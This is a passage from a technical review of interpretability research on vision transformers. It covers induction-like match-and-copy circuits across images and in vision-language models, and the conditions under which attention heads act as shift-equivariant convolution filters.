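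The remaining approach is to trace connections between components. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures how pairs of heads in different layers contribute to classification in a supervised ViT-B/16. Largely the same pairs contributed most in all four classes examined. A general-purpose circuit could produce this result, but the measurement doesn't show what the first head in a pair passes to the second.

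In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) test every connection between components in a supervised vision transformer and an open version of CLIP, one at a time. They replace what the connection carries with its value from a copy of the image in which an inpainting program has removed the object. If the model's preference for the correct class barely changes, they discard the connection. The remaining connections form a small circuit for recognizing that class.

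To reduce computation, the researchers treat all the heads in a layer as one receiver. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this cuts the number of possible connections from 9,504 to 792. The result can show that a head in layer 1 affects attention in layer 6, but not which of the 12 heads in layer 6 use its output. It also can't show whether that output changes where a head attends or only what it copies, a distinction needed to identify induction. A targeted test would avoid most of the computation, because the re-centered maps of Walmer and colleagues already identify the fixed-offset heads. Researchers would only need to trace the connections from those heads to the queries and keys of a few candidate matching heads.

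## Matching and copying across several images

An ordinary image encoder processes one picture at a time, and its training rarely requires copying. Other models receive several pictures at once, on tasks that are hard to solve without using an example. Some classify a picture from a few labeled ones, some fill in the missing part of a grid of pictures, and some combine images with text. If training on images can produce match-and-copy at all, these models are good places to look for it. But they may match whole pictures, regions or words, so a result for one kind of model is weak evidence about the others.

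### Labeled pictures as items in a sequence

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case of induction with image data in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each sequence contained two characters, each followed by its label, and then a query character from the same class as one of them. The model had to give the query's label. The researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so memorizing a character's label didn't help.

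A frozen convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, turned each drawing into a single vector. The transformer received five vectors, $x_1, \ell_1, x_2, \ell_2, x_q$, not patches. The circuit it learned performs induction across separate pictures, and this result doesn't show that a model can do the same with the patches of one image.

Suppose the query matches the first character. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from the label $\ell_1$ to the drawing $x_1$ and adds a record of the drawing to the label's residual stream. In the second layer, an induction head uses K-composition, as in text, to compare the query with the record stored at each label. It attends to $\ell_1$ and copies the label to the output. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in three language models with 3–4 billion parameters, where label tokens store the class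 of the preceding example.

Singh and colleagues measured each head's induction strength as the attention from the query to the correct label minus the attention to the other one:

$$S = a_{x_q \to \ell_{\text{correct}}} - a_{x_q \to \ell_{\text{other}}}$$

With five possible labels, guessing gives 20% accuracy. Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when the model had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence but not to match the pictures. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction strength rose. The model also handled 100 character classes and pairs of labels it had not seen in training.

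Most of the experiments used 50 classes with one drawing each, so the query was exactly the same drawing as its match. This made the task easier than it sounds, and closer to matching a repeated word than to matching two views of one object.

To check which layer produced the answer, the researchers saved the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors, then deleted the first-layer heads' outputs and ran the model again with the saved activations. Accuracy was still 99.98%, so the first layer's direct contribution to the answer was negligible, although it had helped earlier in training. The first layer was nevertheless essential, because the saved activations already contained information from it.

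The ablations suggest that searches of larger image models could miss induction heads if they remove only one head at a time. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction. The strongest one reached about 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, but the model also reached about 98% with only that head switched off. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. The connections were also redundant, with three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads instead of forming separate pairs.

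### Why the jump is sudden

Singh and colleagues also intervened during training. They fixed parts of the circuit at their ideal behavior from the start and measured how quickly the model learned the rest. They found three parts that each improved smoothly when the other two were already in place: attaching a picture to its label, matching the query to that labeled picture, and copying the label to the output. Learning all three together produced the plateau and the jump.

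A toy model shows why. Suppose that a network has to learn three vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its loss depends only on their product:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

where the stars mark the correct values. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to the sizes of $b$ and $c$. When all three are small, none of them gets much of a learning signal, so the loss stays flat. As they grow, they speed each other up. If $b$ and $c$ start at their correct values, $a$ improves smoothly from the beginning.

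More character classes slowed the matching part but not the copying part, while more labels did the reverse. Photograph patches vary far more than 50 characters do, so matching may be the main obstacle to an image version of the circuit, though this is an extrapolation from a very small model.

### Data that favor copying over memorizing

A model can memorize each class's label in its weights if the labels are fixed, but random labels force it to use the examples. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), which uses Omniglot characters, and *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2023) study which data lead a transformer to memorize labels and which lead it to use the examples. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) reproduces their main findings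 in a two-layer transformer with more modern components.

One important property is burstiness, $B$, the number of times a class appears in a sequence that contains it. With eight examples and $B=4$, a sequence contains two classes with four examples each. Higher burstiness, more classes and more variation within each class all favored copying from the examples. Having more classes and more variation plausibly helps by making memorization harder. The researchers distinguished copying from memorization by testing the model on new classes and on familiar classes with swapped labels. Settings that improved copying weakened memorization, and vice versa. The model balanced the two best when each class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, which made some classes much more common than others.

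Photographs are bursty in a sense, because a picture of a wall contains many brick patches. But the patches given to an image classifier don't each come with a label, so finding another brick patch doesn't give it a label to copy.

Huang and colleagues' models formed weaker previous-token heads with rotary position embeddings than with absolute ones, and the rotary models needed more varied data to learn from examples. The difference almost disappeared when the data was varied enough and the sequences were short. If this carries over to images, a rotary model such as DINOv3 might form the first step of the circuit less readily than DINOv2.

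Huang and colleagues then added a second type of input, so that each example consisted of an item of the original type, a matching item of the new type, and a label. The model kept its previous-token circuit and mainly improved the matching step. Disabling the strongest previous-token head reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 19.9%, and disabling the strongest induction head reduced it to 6.2%, about chance for 16 labels. This is strong evidence that both steps are necessary in this model. The items in this experiment were synthetic vectors, but the effects of class number and burstiness also appeared when the second type consisted of Omniglot characters or ImageNet photographs.

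### When no example contains the answer

In all of these experiments, the correct label is somewhere in the sequence. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied cases where it may not be. They created three tasks, each with its own random assignment of labels to items. The model saw four labeled examples from one task and a query item that was not among them, so it had to identify the task from the examples and recall the query's label in that task. The items were again synthetic vectors.

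A two-layer model with one head per layer learned this in three stages:

| Stage | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | Query attends to the example labels | Query attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the example labels | 100% |

In the first stage, the model ignores the examples and guesses among the query's three possible labels. The second stage is more surprising, because the model does much better without checking which label belongs to which item. Minegishi and colleagues explained this in a simpler version with two tasks, where no two items share a label within a task. If one of the query's two possible labels appears next to another item, it must be wrong. With $K$ items and four examples, this happens with probability

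$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{K-2}{4}}{\binom{K-1}{4}} = \frac{4}{K-1}$$

and the model has to guess the rest of the time, so its accuracy is $p + (1-p)/2$. With nine items, this gives 75%. Trained models closely followed the predicted accuracies.

The final circuit attaches each label to its item, as an induction circuit does, but it uses these pairs to work out the task because there is no matching item to find. A model can therefore perform well from examples, and even have a head that attends from each label to the preceding item, without using induction. Identifying induction also requires showing that the model's success depends on finding a particular match.

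### Completing a grid of pictures

The same ambiguity arises in models that learn a visual task from an example. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied MAE-VQGAN, a masked autoencoder that predicts entries in a learned codebook of image pieces instead of raw pixels. Its training data include figures from computer vision papers, which often show inputs and outputs side by side. The model receives a 2 by 2 grid. The top row has a picture and its transformed version, such as a photograph and a mask of its main object, and the bottom row has a new picture and an empty square for the model to fill in.

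The model could match each part of the new picture to a similar part of the example and copy the corresponding piece of the example's answer. It could also identify the task as "segment the main object" and perform it without copying anything.

Hojel and colleagues looked for heads that represent the task. They scored each head's output at each token by how much it varied across all tasks, compared with how much it varied within one task:

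$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance over all tasks}}{\text{average variance within a task}}$$

The best head shown scored 2.17, compared with 0.13 and 0.23 for two random heads, and its outputs formed clear clusters by task. However, a high score can be misleading. Segmentation masks have different colors from photographs, so a head that responds only to color would also separate some of the tasks.

For a causal test, the researchers averaged each head's output over many examples of a task. They then removed the example from the grid and inserted some of these averages while the model processed a new picture. The model has 512 heads, so there are $2^{512}$ subsets of heads even without distinguishing between tokens. To search them, the researchers gave each position a probability of being overwritten, tried random selections on ten images, and raised the probabilities of selections that worked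 well. The averages at the selected positions are the task vectors.

| Task | One example in the grid | Task vectors, no example | Averages at random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (overlap, higher is better) | 0.338 | 0.353 | 0.170 |
| Brightening a dark image (error, lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.458 | 3.000 |
| Colorization (error) | 0.618 | 0.453 | 3.025 |
| Filling in a missing square (error) | 0.550 | 0.480 | 2.350 |

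The patched model matched or beat the original on every task and used 22.5% less computation because it no longer had to process an example. The gain on segmentation is smaller than the variation between test sets. The comparison also favors the task vectors, because the researchers chose the vectors' positions using ten images with known answers, while the original model received one example.

For segmentation, inserting averages only in the decoder gave almost the full effect (0.29–0.34, depending on the test set), while inserting them only in the encoder gave 0.09–0.14. The decoder therefore matters here too, as it probably would for induction at masked patches.

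These results resemble function vectors more than induction heads. An average over many examples can't supply a specific part of one example's answer, and the patched run contains no example to match. But the results show only that the model *can* do these tasks without copying. In a normal run, it may still compare the new picture with the example, either to identify the task or as a second strategy. Each of the four tasks also applies one general rule to every picture. A better test for copying would use arbitrary pairings, such as a different color for each shape, so that the model could get the right answer only from the example.

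Some evidence suggests that this model is bad at literal match-and-copy. In *Stable Diffusion Models are Secretly Good at Visual In-Context Learning*, Oorloff, Sindagi and colleagues (2025) gave it an example picture with the correct answer, then used the same picture as the query. Copying the example's answer would have solved the task, but the model still did poorly.

### Matching regions in a diffusion model

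Stable Diffusion generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Its self-attention layers let regions of the picture exchange information. In *Analogist*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed two pictures in a grid and mapped the attention from chosen points in one picture to every part of the other. The attention linked corresponding parts, such as eyes to eyes. These maps cover a few selected points, but they suggest that the model can match regions across pictures by content without training on example-based tasks.

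Gu and colleagues used this to transfer edits. They took the attention between the example picture and the new picture, and copied it onto the attention between the example's answer and the missing answer. Oorloff and colleagues went further and rebuilt the attention operation itself. Let $A$ be the example picture, $B$ its answer and $C$ the new picture. In certain layers, they computed

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_C K_A^\top}{\tau\sqrt{d}}\right)V_B$$

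where $\tau$ controls how concentrated the attention is. Each region of the new picture finds similar regions of the example, then receives content from the same places in the example's answer.

This is very close to what an induction circuit does, except that the researchers perform the function of the previous-token head themselves, by taking keys from one image and values from the same locations in another.

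The method beat the original grid-completion model by 8.9 percentage points on segmentation, and using five examples instead of one added another 11.6 points. The method also adjusted the generation process in several ways, and the researchers chose example pictures that resembled the new one. The results show that Stable Diffusion's features are good enough for matching and that copying from the matched places is useful, but not that Stable Diffusion connects matching to copying on its own.

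### Generators that predict image tokens in order

Some image generators are much closer to language models. LlamaGen converts a picture into a grid of tokens from a finite codebook, then learns to predict them one at a time, row by row. It uses a causal mask and puts a token for the desired class first. Induction heads form in text models under these conditions.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand Before You Generate*, plotted attention maps for LlamaGen-B (111 million parameters). Across layers and positions, most of the attention went to neighboring tokens and to the class token at the start, although the model could attend to everything it had already generated. They conclude that the model relies mainly on local information and the class.

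This makes widespread long-distance copying unlikely on ordinary pictures, but it doesn't rule out induction heads. In the small language models of Elhage and colleagues, induction heads attended to the start token whenever they found no match. Some of the attention to the class token in LlamaGen could likewise come from induction heads without a match. But heads could also attend to that token because the class is useful information, and the maps don't show which explanation is right.

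Exact token matches may well be rare. Yue and colleagues also found that slightly changing a picture can produce completely different tokens, so two copies of an object in one photograph could have few tokens in common. A finite vocabulary makes exact repetition possible in principle, but it doesn't ensure that repeated content is given the same tokens. The models with the most language-like training may therefore gain little from exact matching.

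### Retrieving a picture in a vision-language model

Vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which processes image tokens and words in one sequence. The language model usually has induction heads already, which may or may not also work with images.

Huang and colleagues compared attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with those in its text-only counterpart. They ranked previous-token heads by their attention to the preceding token, and induction heads by the final query's attention to the labels of examples from its own class. Seven of the top ten heads on each measure were among the text-only model's top 20, so the vision-language model probably inherited much of this circuit. On a task where guessing scores 50%, disabling the top five previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 74% to 65%, and disabling the top five induction heads reduced it to 58%. The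 test used only 50 queries, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

The labels in this task are text, so a head that finds the right label by matching pictures still attends to and copies a word. Some models may hardly use the example pictures. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) reports that most of the models tested performed about equally well when the example images were completely black. Good few-shot performance is therefore not evidence that a model matches pictures.

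The usual test for copying does not work for questions about one picture among many. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, a model may answer from a photograph or chart without repeating any text in the prompt. They instead measured how much attention goes from the question to the relevant passage or picture, and subtracted the attention measured when "N/A" replaced the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the heads they found reduced accuracy on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, while masking random heads reduced it to 32.2%. Many of the heads again came from the language model. Of the top 58 for text retrieval, 46 were also in the top group of the text-only version.

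A head can attend to the right picture without passing on useful information about it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured the two separately in four vision-language models. Their prompts contained several photographs and named an object, such as a zebra, that appeared in only one. "Pointer" heads gave the most attention to that photograph. The best one in each model was right 87–92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. To find "writer" heads, the researchers trained a small network on each head's output to pick out the correct photograph from 1,200 candidates. The network succeeded 47–60% of the time with the best heads and 8–10% of the time with a typical head.

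Only 35–47 heads were in the top 100 on both measures. On a separate test with several photographs, removing these heads reduced accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only pointers had a weaker effect, and removing heads that were only writers had little more effect than removing random heads. These results support testing both matching and copying, as Olsson and colleagues did for text. However, these heads connect the *word* "zebra" to a picture of one, which is different from finding a picture that resembles another.

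### Position as an index to an object

One vision-language circuit uses position to retrieve content. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of several colored shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. "Position-ID heads" in layers 18–21 determined the object's location, and then "feature-retrieval heads" in layers 21–27 retrieved its color and shape.

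The researchers used activation patching to distinguish heads that represent an object's location from heads that retrieve its features. Suppose a picture has object A on the left and B on the right, and the caption has already described A. In the first test, the researchers copied a head's output from a picture with A and B swapped. This should make the model describe A if the head represents the location of the remaining object, but have no effect if the head retrieves features, because the remaining object is still B. In the second test, they copied activations from a picture with a new object, C, in B's place. Patching a location head should have no effect here because the location is the same, but patching a feature-retrieval head should make the model describe C. Different heads had the largest effects in the two tests.

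The researchers also changed the keys of the image tokens directly. For two locations, they calculated the average difference $D$ between the keys of objects there, across many pictures. They added $D$ to the keys at the first location and subtracted it at the second:

$$K'_1 = K_1 + D, \qquad K'_2 = K_2 - D$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one object, so $D$ mainly represents the change of location. When the researchers then asked for the color of the object at the first location, the model gave the color of the object at the second. The intervention was 93–99% effective in layers 21–28 and much less effective when limited to earlier layers.

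The feature-retrieval heads therefore find their source by position and copy its content. An earlier stage seems to do the reverse, matching the caption's colors and shapes to objects to find their locations. This sequence resembles the position-based variant of induction in GPT-2, but the vision-language model looks up a particular object, while an induction circuit finds what came after a matching context.

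When objects shared colors and shapes, the location signal was weaker and the model made more mistakes. With nine objects, accuracy was 99% for distinct objects and 89% for similar ones. Replacing the model's internal state at layer 18 with an average from the easier pictures raised accuracy on similar objects to 94%, so poor location signals explain about half of the gap. These experiments tested only one model, and the pictures contained simple shapes on a regular grid, where position is an unusually reliable way to identify an object.

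### An induction score for image tokens

No published study appears to have measured an induction score on image tokens. Huang and colleagues scored attention to text labels, and the retrieval studies scored attention from words to pictures. Speech research has come closer. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports separate prefix-matching scores for speech and text tokens and compares the heads that score highly on each.

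LlamaGen would be the easiest image model to test, because the score used for text needs almost no changes. Researchers could fill the grid with random tokens, repeat one block, and run the repeated-sequence test. They would need to vary the distance between the two copies so that a head that attends at a fixed offset could not get a high score.

Induction is harder to test on image tokens in a vision-language model, because the tokens are continuous and training usually rewards only text prediction. Training could therefore produce a head that is excellent at induction on words but does not copy the successor of an image token.

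## When an attention head acts as a shift-equivariant filter

The induction circuit pairs a head that attends by position with a head that attends by content. The positional head resembles a convolutional filter, which treats every part of an image alike. A head that attends purely by content also does the same thing wherever an object appears, but its attention weights depend on the image, while the positional head's are fixed.

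### What "translation-invariant" means for a head

Convolution is translation-equivariant because its output moves with the image. Researchers often call it a "translation-invariant operator", which is misleading because only the filter's weights stay the same.

For an attention head, let $A_{ij}(x)$ be the weight from patch $i$ to patch $j$ on image $x$, and let $T$ shift the image by $t$ patches. Assume for now that the image wraps around, so that patches leaving on the right return on the left. The head is shift-equivariant if its weights move with the image,

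$$A_{i+t,\,j+t}(Tx) = A_{ij}(x)$$

and the content it copies moves too.

*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia et al., 2023) uses a slightly more general definition, $f(g \cdot x) = g' \cdot f(x)$, where $g$ shifts the input and $g'$ shifts the output. The two shifts can differ in size. With 16-pixel patches, for example, moving a picture by 16 pixels should move its tokens by one place. If $g'$ does nothing, the function is invariant. Averaging an equivariant model's patch tokens at the end can make it invariant, because the average discards their locations.

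### The four parts of an attention score

With absolute position embeddings, a first-layer head compares $x_i + e_i$ with $x_j + e_j$, where $x$ is content and $e$ is position. Writing $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$ and ignoring normalization, the score is

$$(x_i + e_i)^\top M (x_j + e_j) = x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M x_j + e_i^\top M e_j$$

| Term | Example | When it is compatible with shifts |
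|---|---|---|
| Content–content, $x_i^\top M x_j$ | A patch of fur attends to other fur | Always |
| Content–position, $x_i^\top M e_j$ | A patch of sky attends to the top row | If it is the same for every position $j$ |
| Position–content, $e_i^\top M x_j$ | Patches in the bottom row attend to bright patches | If it is the same for every position $i$ |
| Position–position, $e_i^\top M e_j$ | Each patch attends to its left neighbor | If it depends only on the offset $j-i$ |

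Nothing in the architecture enforces the last three conditions. Relative position encodings do. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, use a version from language modeling that replaces each position with something that doesn't depend on absolute location:

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top \hat{W}_K r_\delta + u^\top W_K x_j + v^\top \hat{W}_K r_\delta$$

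Here $r_\delta$ is a vector for the offset $\delta = j - i$, $\hat{W}_K$ is a separate key matrix for offsets, and $u$ and $v$ are learned vectors that belong to the head. Every term now depends only on content, the offset, or both.

Rotary scores also use position only through the offset, so they don't change when all positions move together, as *Platonic Transformers* (2025) proves.

Any attention score of the form $s(x_i, x_j, j-i)$ makes the head shift-equivariant on a wrapped image. Shifting the image by $t$ patches moves the content at $i$ and $j$ to $i+t$ and $j+t$, so the offset between them stays the same. Each pair of patches therefore keeps its score and softmax weight, and the head produces the same output $t$ patches further on.

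### Fixed weights and content-dependent weights

Suppose that only the position–position term matters and that it depends only on the offset. The head then gives weight $a(\delta)$ to the patch at offset $\delta$, whatever the image contains. With $W = W_O W_V$, and leaving position out of the copied values, its output is

$$h_i = \sum_\delta a(\delta)\, W x_{i+\delta}$$

A convolution has the form $\sum_\delta W_\delta\, x_{i+\delta}$, with a separate matrix for each offset. The head is a restricted convolution because it applies the same matrix at every offset, scaled by positive weights that sum to one. A simple edge detector that subtracts the right neighbor from the left therefore needs two heads whose matrices have opposite signs.

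A content-driven head changes its weights with each image. *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) describes attention as a "dynamic lightweight convolution", lightweight because all channels share the same weights and dynamic because the model recomputes those weights from its input. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) likewise treats both operations as ways of selecting and combining neighbors. A convolution selects neighbors by position, while attention can select them by similarity.

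If a head uses only the content–content term, shuffling the patches shuffles its outputs in the same way. A whole-patch shift on a wrapped image is one kind of shuffle, so the head is also shift-equivariant. *Neighborhood Attention Transformer* (Hassani, Walton and colleagues, 2022) gives essentially this argument, and Ding and colleagues use the same property.

A head can therefore gather information from patches of fur all over an image and still be perfectly equivariant. If the animal moves, its fur patches and the attention between them move with it. Equivariance is therefore no evidence against a head gathering information by semantic content.

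In a small example, five tokens form a circle, and each contains a single number. One head attends by position and always copies the token to its left. The other attends by content, using each token's number as its query, key and value, so its score between two tokens is the product of their numbers.

| Input | Left-neighbor head | Content head |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1.79, 0.60, 1.33, 0.60, 0.60 |
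| Shifted right by one: 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0.60, 1.79, 0.60, 1.33, 0.60 |
| Third and fourth tokens swapped: 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 1 | 1.79, 0.60, 0.60, 1.33, 0.60 |

For the first token, the content head's scores are 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the first and third tokens weights of 0.84 and 0.11, which produces an output of 1.79. Shifting the input shifts both heads' outputs, so we need a different change, such as swapping two tokens, to distinguish the heads. The content head's outputs swap in the same way, but the left-neighbor head's outputs don't, because some tokens now have different left neighbors.

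Changing the content also distinguishes the two heads. If the third token changes from 1 to 2, the content head's weight from the first token to the third rises from 0.11 to 0.49, while the left-neighbor head's weights stay the same.

Fixed weights don't guarantee equivariance either. A head that always attends to the first position outputs 2 everywhere on the original input and 0 everywhere on the shifted one. The informally described "corner head" would also fail to be equivariant if it does attend to the image's corners.

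On a wrapped grid, a shift-equivariant operation is a convolution if and only if it is linear. A head with fixed attention weights is linear because its response to the sum of two inputs is the sum of its responses to each. A content-driven head is shift-equivariant but not linear, because adding something to the image changes where the head attends.

Many heads could lie between these extremes. A head might attend only to nearby patches and weight them by content. It would still be equivariant if its neighborhood moved with the query patch.

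### How attention can reproduce a convolution

Cordonnier and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can perform any convolution if it has enough heads. With $N_h$ heads of dimension $D_h$, an output of dimension $D_{out}$ and a relative position encoding with at least three dimensions, the layer can express any convolution with a $\sqrt{N_h} \times \sqrt{N_h}$ kernel and up to $\min(D_h, D_{out})$ output channels. A 3 by 3 kernel therefore takes nine heads.

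The construction gives each head one position in the kernel. First, set the content query and key matrices to zero, which leaves only the last term of the relative score. Then, for a head that should read the pixel at offset $\Delta = (\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$, set $\hat{W}_K$ to the identity and choose

$$r_\delta = \left(\|\delta\|^2,\ \delta_1,\ \delta_2\right), \qquad v = -\alpha\,(1,\ -2\Delta_1,\ -2\Delta_2)$$

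Multiplying these gives a score of $-\alpha\|\delta - \Delta\|^2$ plus a constant, which the softmax ignores. The score is highest at the target offset and falls off with squared distance from it, so the attention forms a bell-shaped spot. As $\alpha$ grows, the spot narrows and each head comes closer to copying the target pixel exactly. Away from the borders, that pixel receives about 32% of the attention when $\alpha = 1$ and 97% when $\alpha = 5$.

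Each head then multiplies its pixel by its own matrix, and the layer adds the results:

$$\sum_h W^{(h)} x_{i+\Delta^{(h)}}$$

This is exactly a convolution, with the matrix for each kernel position supplied by a different head.

Cordonnier and colleagues also proved that the heads don't each have to attend to a single pixel, as long as weighted combinations of their attention patterns can isolate each pixel. For example, if one head gives two pixels weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.25 and 0.75, then 1.5 times the first pattern minus 0.5 times the second gives weights of 1 and 0. Blurry positional heads can therefore form a sharp filter together, which someone studying them one at a time could miss.

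A Base vision transformer has 12 heads, enough for a 3 by 3 kernel, but each head has only 64 dimensions. The theorem's condition on head size therefore limits its guarantee to 64 output channels, while the residual stream has 768.

Cordonnier and colleagues treated each pixel as a token, so a 5 by 5 kernel would need 25 heads. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, extended the result to patches, where a convolution over pixels can cross from one patch into the next. In their construction, nine heads collect the current patch and its eight neighbors, and the output matrix performs the pixel-level convolution. This works for any kernel less than twice as wide as a patch, which covers the usual sizes. They also proved that eight heads are too few for some kernels.

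This version requires each head to be as wide as the patch vectors, which isn't true of ordinary vision transformers. It also requires the attention score to include a term that depends only on position, so the proof doesn't cover models with only absolute embeddings. Such models may still come close if they store position and content in separate directions of the residual stream, because a head's query and key matrices can then read position and ignore content. The fixed-offset heads in trained models with absolute embeddings suggest something like this is possible.

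### What training finds

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Cordonnier and colleagues therefore trained networks of six attention layers, with nine heads each, on CIFAR-10. They compared three kinds of attention:

| Model | What attention can depend on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic encoding | A bell-shaped spot at a learned offset | 93.8% |
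| Learned relative encoding | Any pattern of offsets | 91.8% |
| Learned relative encoding with content | Offsets and content | 87.1% |
| ResNet18, a convolutional network | Fixed 3 by 3 neighborhoods in most layers | 93.8% |

In the first model, the heads started at random offsets and spread out into a grid around the query pixel. The first two layers attended locally, while deeper layers also attended to more distant pixels. But these heads had no access to content, so training could only adjust where each head attended and how widely.

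The second model is a better test because its heads could learn any pattern of offsets. In the first two layers, and to some extent in the third, some heads learned to attend to single pixels at a fixed offset. Others learned broad symmetric or long-range patterns that would not fit in a small convolution kernel.

The third model is the closest to an ordinary transformer. Some heads in its second and third layers still attended at a fixed shift from the query pixel, while others relied more on content. So training can produce filter-like heads even when content is available. But these maps are averages over 100 images, so they don't show how much each head's attention weights varied from image to image. The model also had the lowest accuracy, which the researchers attribute to its extra parameters making it harder to train. A better-trained model might have a different mix of positional and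 content-based heads.

Another experiment suggests that networks don't need complete kernels. In a variant whose heads could attend to stretched regions, Cordonnier and colleagues removed 15 of the 54 heads because they attended either to a very thin stripe or almost uniformly. Five of the six layers then had too few heads for a full 3 by 3 kernel. After further training, accuracy returned to its original 93.4%.

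Li and colleagues found a much larger effect from the starting weights. They trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The network reached 69.8% accuracy when it used attention from a random start for all 400 epochs. It reached 78.7% when they trained it with 5 by 5 convolutions for 200 epochs, converted these to attention heads using the theorem, and trained it for another 200 epochs. Both final networks had the same architecture and could express the same functions, but on this small dataset, training from a random start didn't find the better solution.

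Convolutions alone reached 76.1% in 400 epochs, so letting the heads move away from fixed filters added about 2.6 points. A convolution seems to be a good starting point for these heads, but not their best final form.

### What breaks equivariance

Absolute position embeddings are the most obvious cause. The model adds a fixed vector at each grid position, so a cat receives different position vectors when it shifts within the image. These vectors also enter the values, so even a head whose attention weights depend only on offset copies $W(x_j + e_j)$, which includes the source patch's location.

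When the camera moves, a real photograph loses content at one border and gains new content at the other, rather than wrapping around. These changes can affect a content-driven head's output everywhere in the image, because a bright object entering on the left may attract attention from every patch. They affect a small fixed filter's output only near the border. A content-driven head's equivariance is therefore more fragile than a filter's, even though both satisfy the same definition on a wrapped image.

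Borders probably also explain an apparent disagreement about relative encodings. Ding and colleagues state that the relative position bias in the Swin transformer is not shift-equivariant. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, state that relative schemes preserve equivariance at the level of tokens. Suppose five tokens stand in a row and a shift moves each one place to the right, wrapping the last around to the front. The token that was just to its left is now four places to its right, so the bias between them changes. Two tokens that move without wrapping keep the same offset and therefore the same bias.

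Swin also breaks equivariance by dividing the image into windows and allowing attention only within each one. An object that fits inside one window may straddle two after a shift. Hassani and colleagues instead let each position attend to its nearest neighbors, so the neighborhood slides with the query. At the corners, several positions share the same neighborhood to keep its size constant, which loses some equivariance there. In models of the same size, sliding neighborhoods reached 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet and Swin's windows reached 81.3%. This gain in ordinary accuracy is small and may not come from equivariance.

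In practice, equivariance most often fails because the shift is smaller than a patch. Moving an image by one pixel changes the contents of every 16-pixel patch, so the new tokens aren't a rearrangement of the old ones. Of the 256 shifts by 0 to 15 pixels in each direction, only the shift by zero leaves the patches intact. The model can therefore fail to be equivariant to shifts of the image even when an attention head is perfectly equivariant to shifts of its tokens.

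### Two ways to restore it

Ding and colleagues use a method called polyphase anchoring to make the patch boundaries follow the image. It divides the pixels into interleaved grids, each containing every 16th pixel in both directions. It then finds the grid with the largest norm, a measure of how large its values are, and shifts the image so that this grid lines up with the top-left corners of the patches. When the image moves, the same pixels still form the grid with the largest norm, so the boundaries move with them.

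For example, suppose the patches are two pixels wide and the row is 1, 5, 0, 4, 2, 3. The pixels in the even places (5, 4, 3) have a larger norm than those in the odd places (1, 0, 2), so the method shifts the row left by one and cuts it into (5, 0), (4, 2) and (3, 1). If the row first moves right by one, it becomes 3, 1, 5, 0, 4, 2. The larger-norm pixels are then already in the odd places, so the method cuts the row without shifting it and gets (3, 1), (5, 0) and (4, 2), which are the same three patches rotated by one place.

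The researchers applied the same idea to window attention and replaced position embeddings with a convolution that wraps around at the borders. They measured consistency, the share of images for which the model predicts the same class before and after a random shift of up to 15 pixels. It rose from 86.6% to 100% in a Small vision transformer and from 85.6% to 100% in a Base one. Accuracy on unshifted images rose by 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. The benefit was much larger on the worst of 30 shifts per image, where the modified Small model beat the original by 22.4 percentage points.

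These guarantees cover shifts by whole pixels that wrap around. Michaeli and Soudry wanted a model that also handles shifts by fractions of a pixel, so they treat the image as samples of a smooth continuous signal, in which a half-pixel shift has an exact meaning. Sampling such a signal too coarsely causes aliasing, where fine detail appears as false coarse detail that changes with the shift. To limit aliasing, their model filters out the finest detail before each reduction in resolution and takes similar precautions around its nonlinear functions.

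Standard softmax attention isn't equivariant to fractional shifts, even though it is equivariant to whole-patch ones. Michaeli and Soudry therefore replace it with an operation of the form

$$Q\, f(K^\top V)$$

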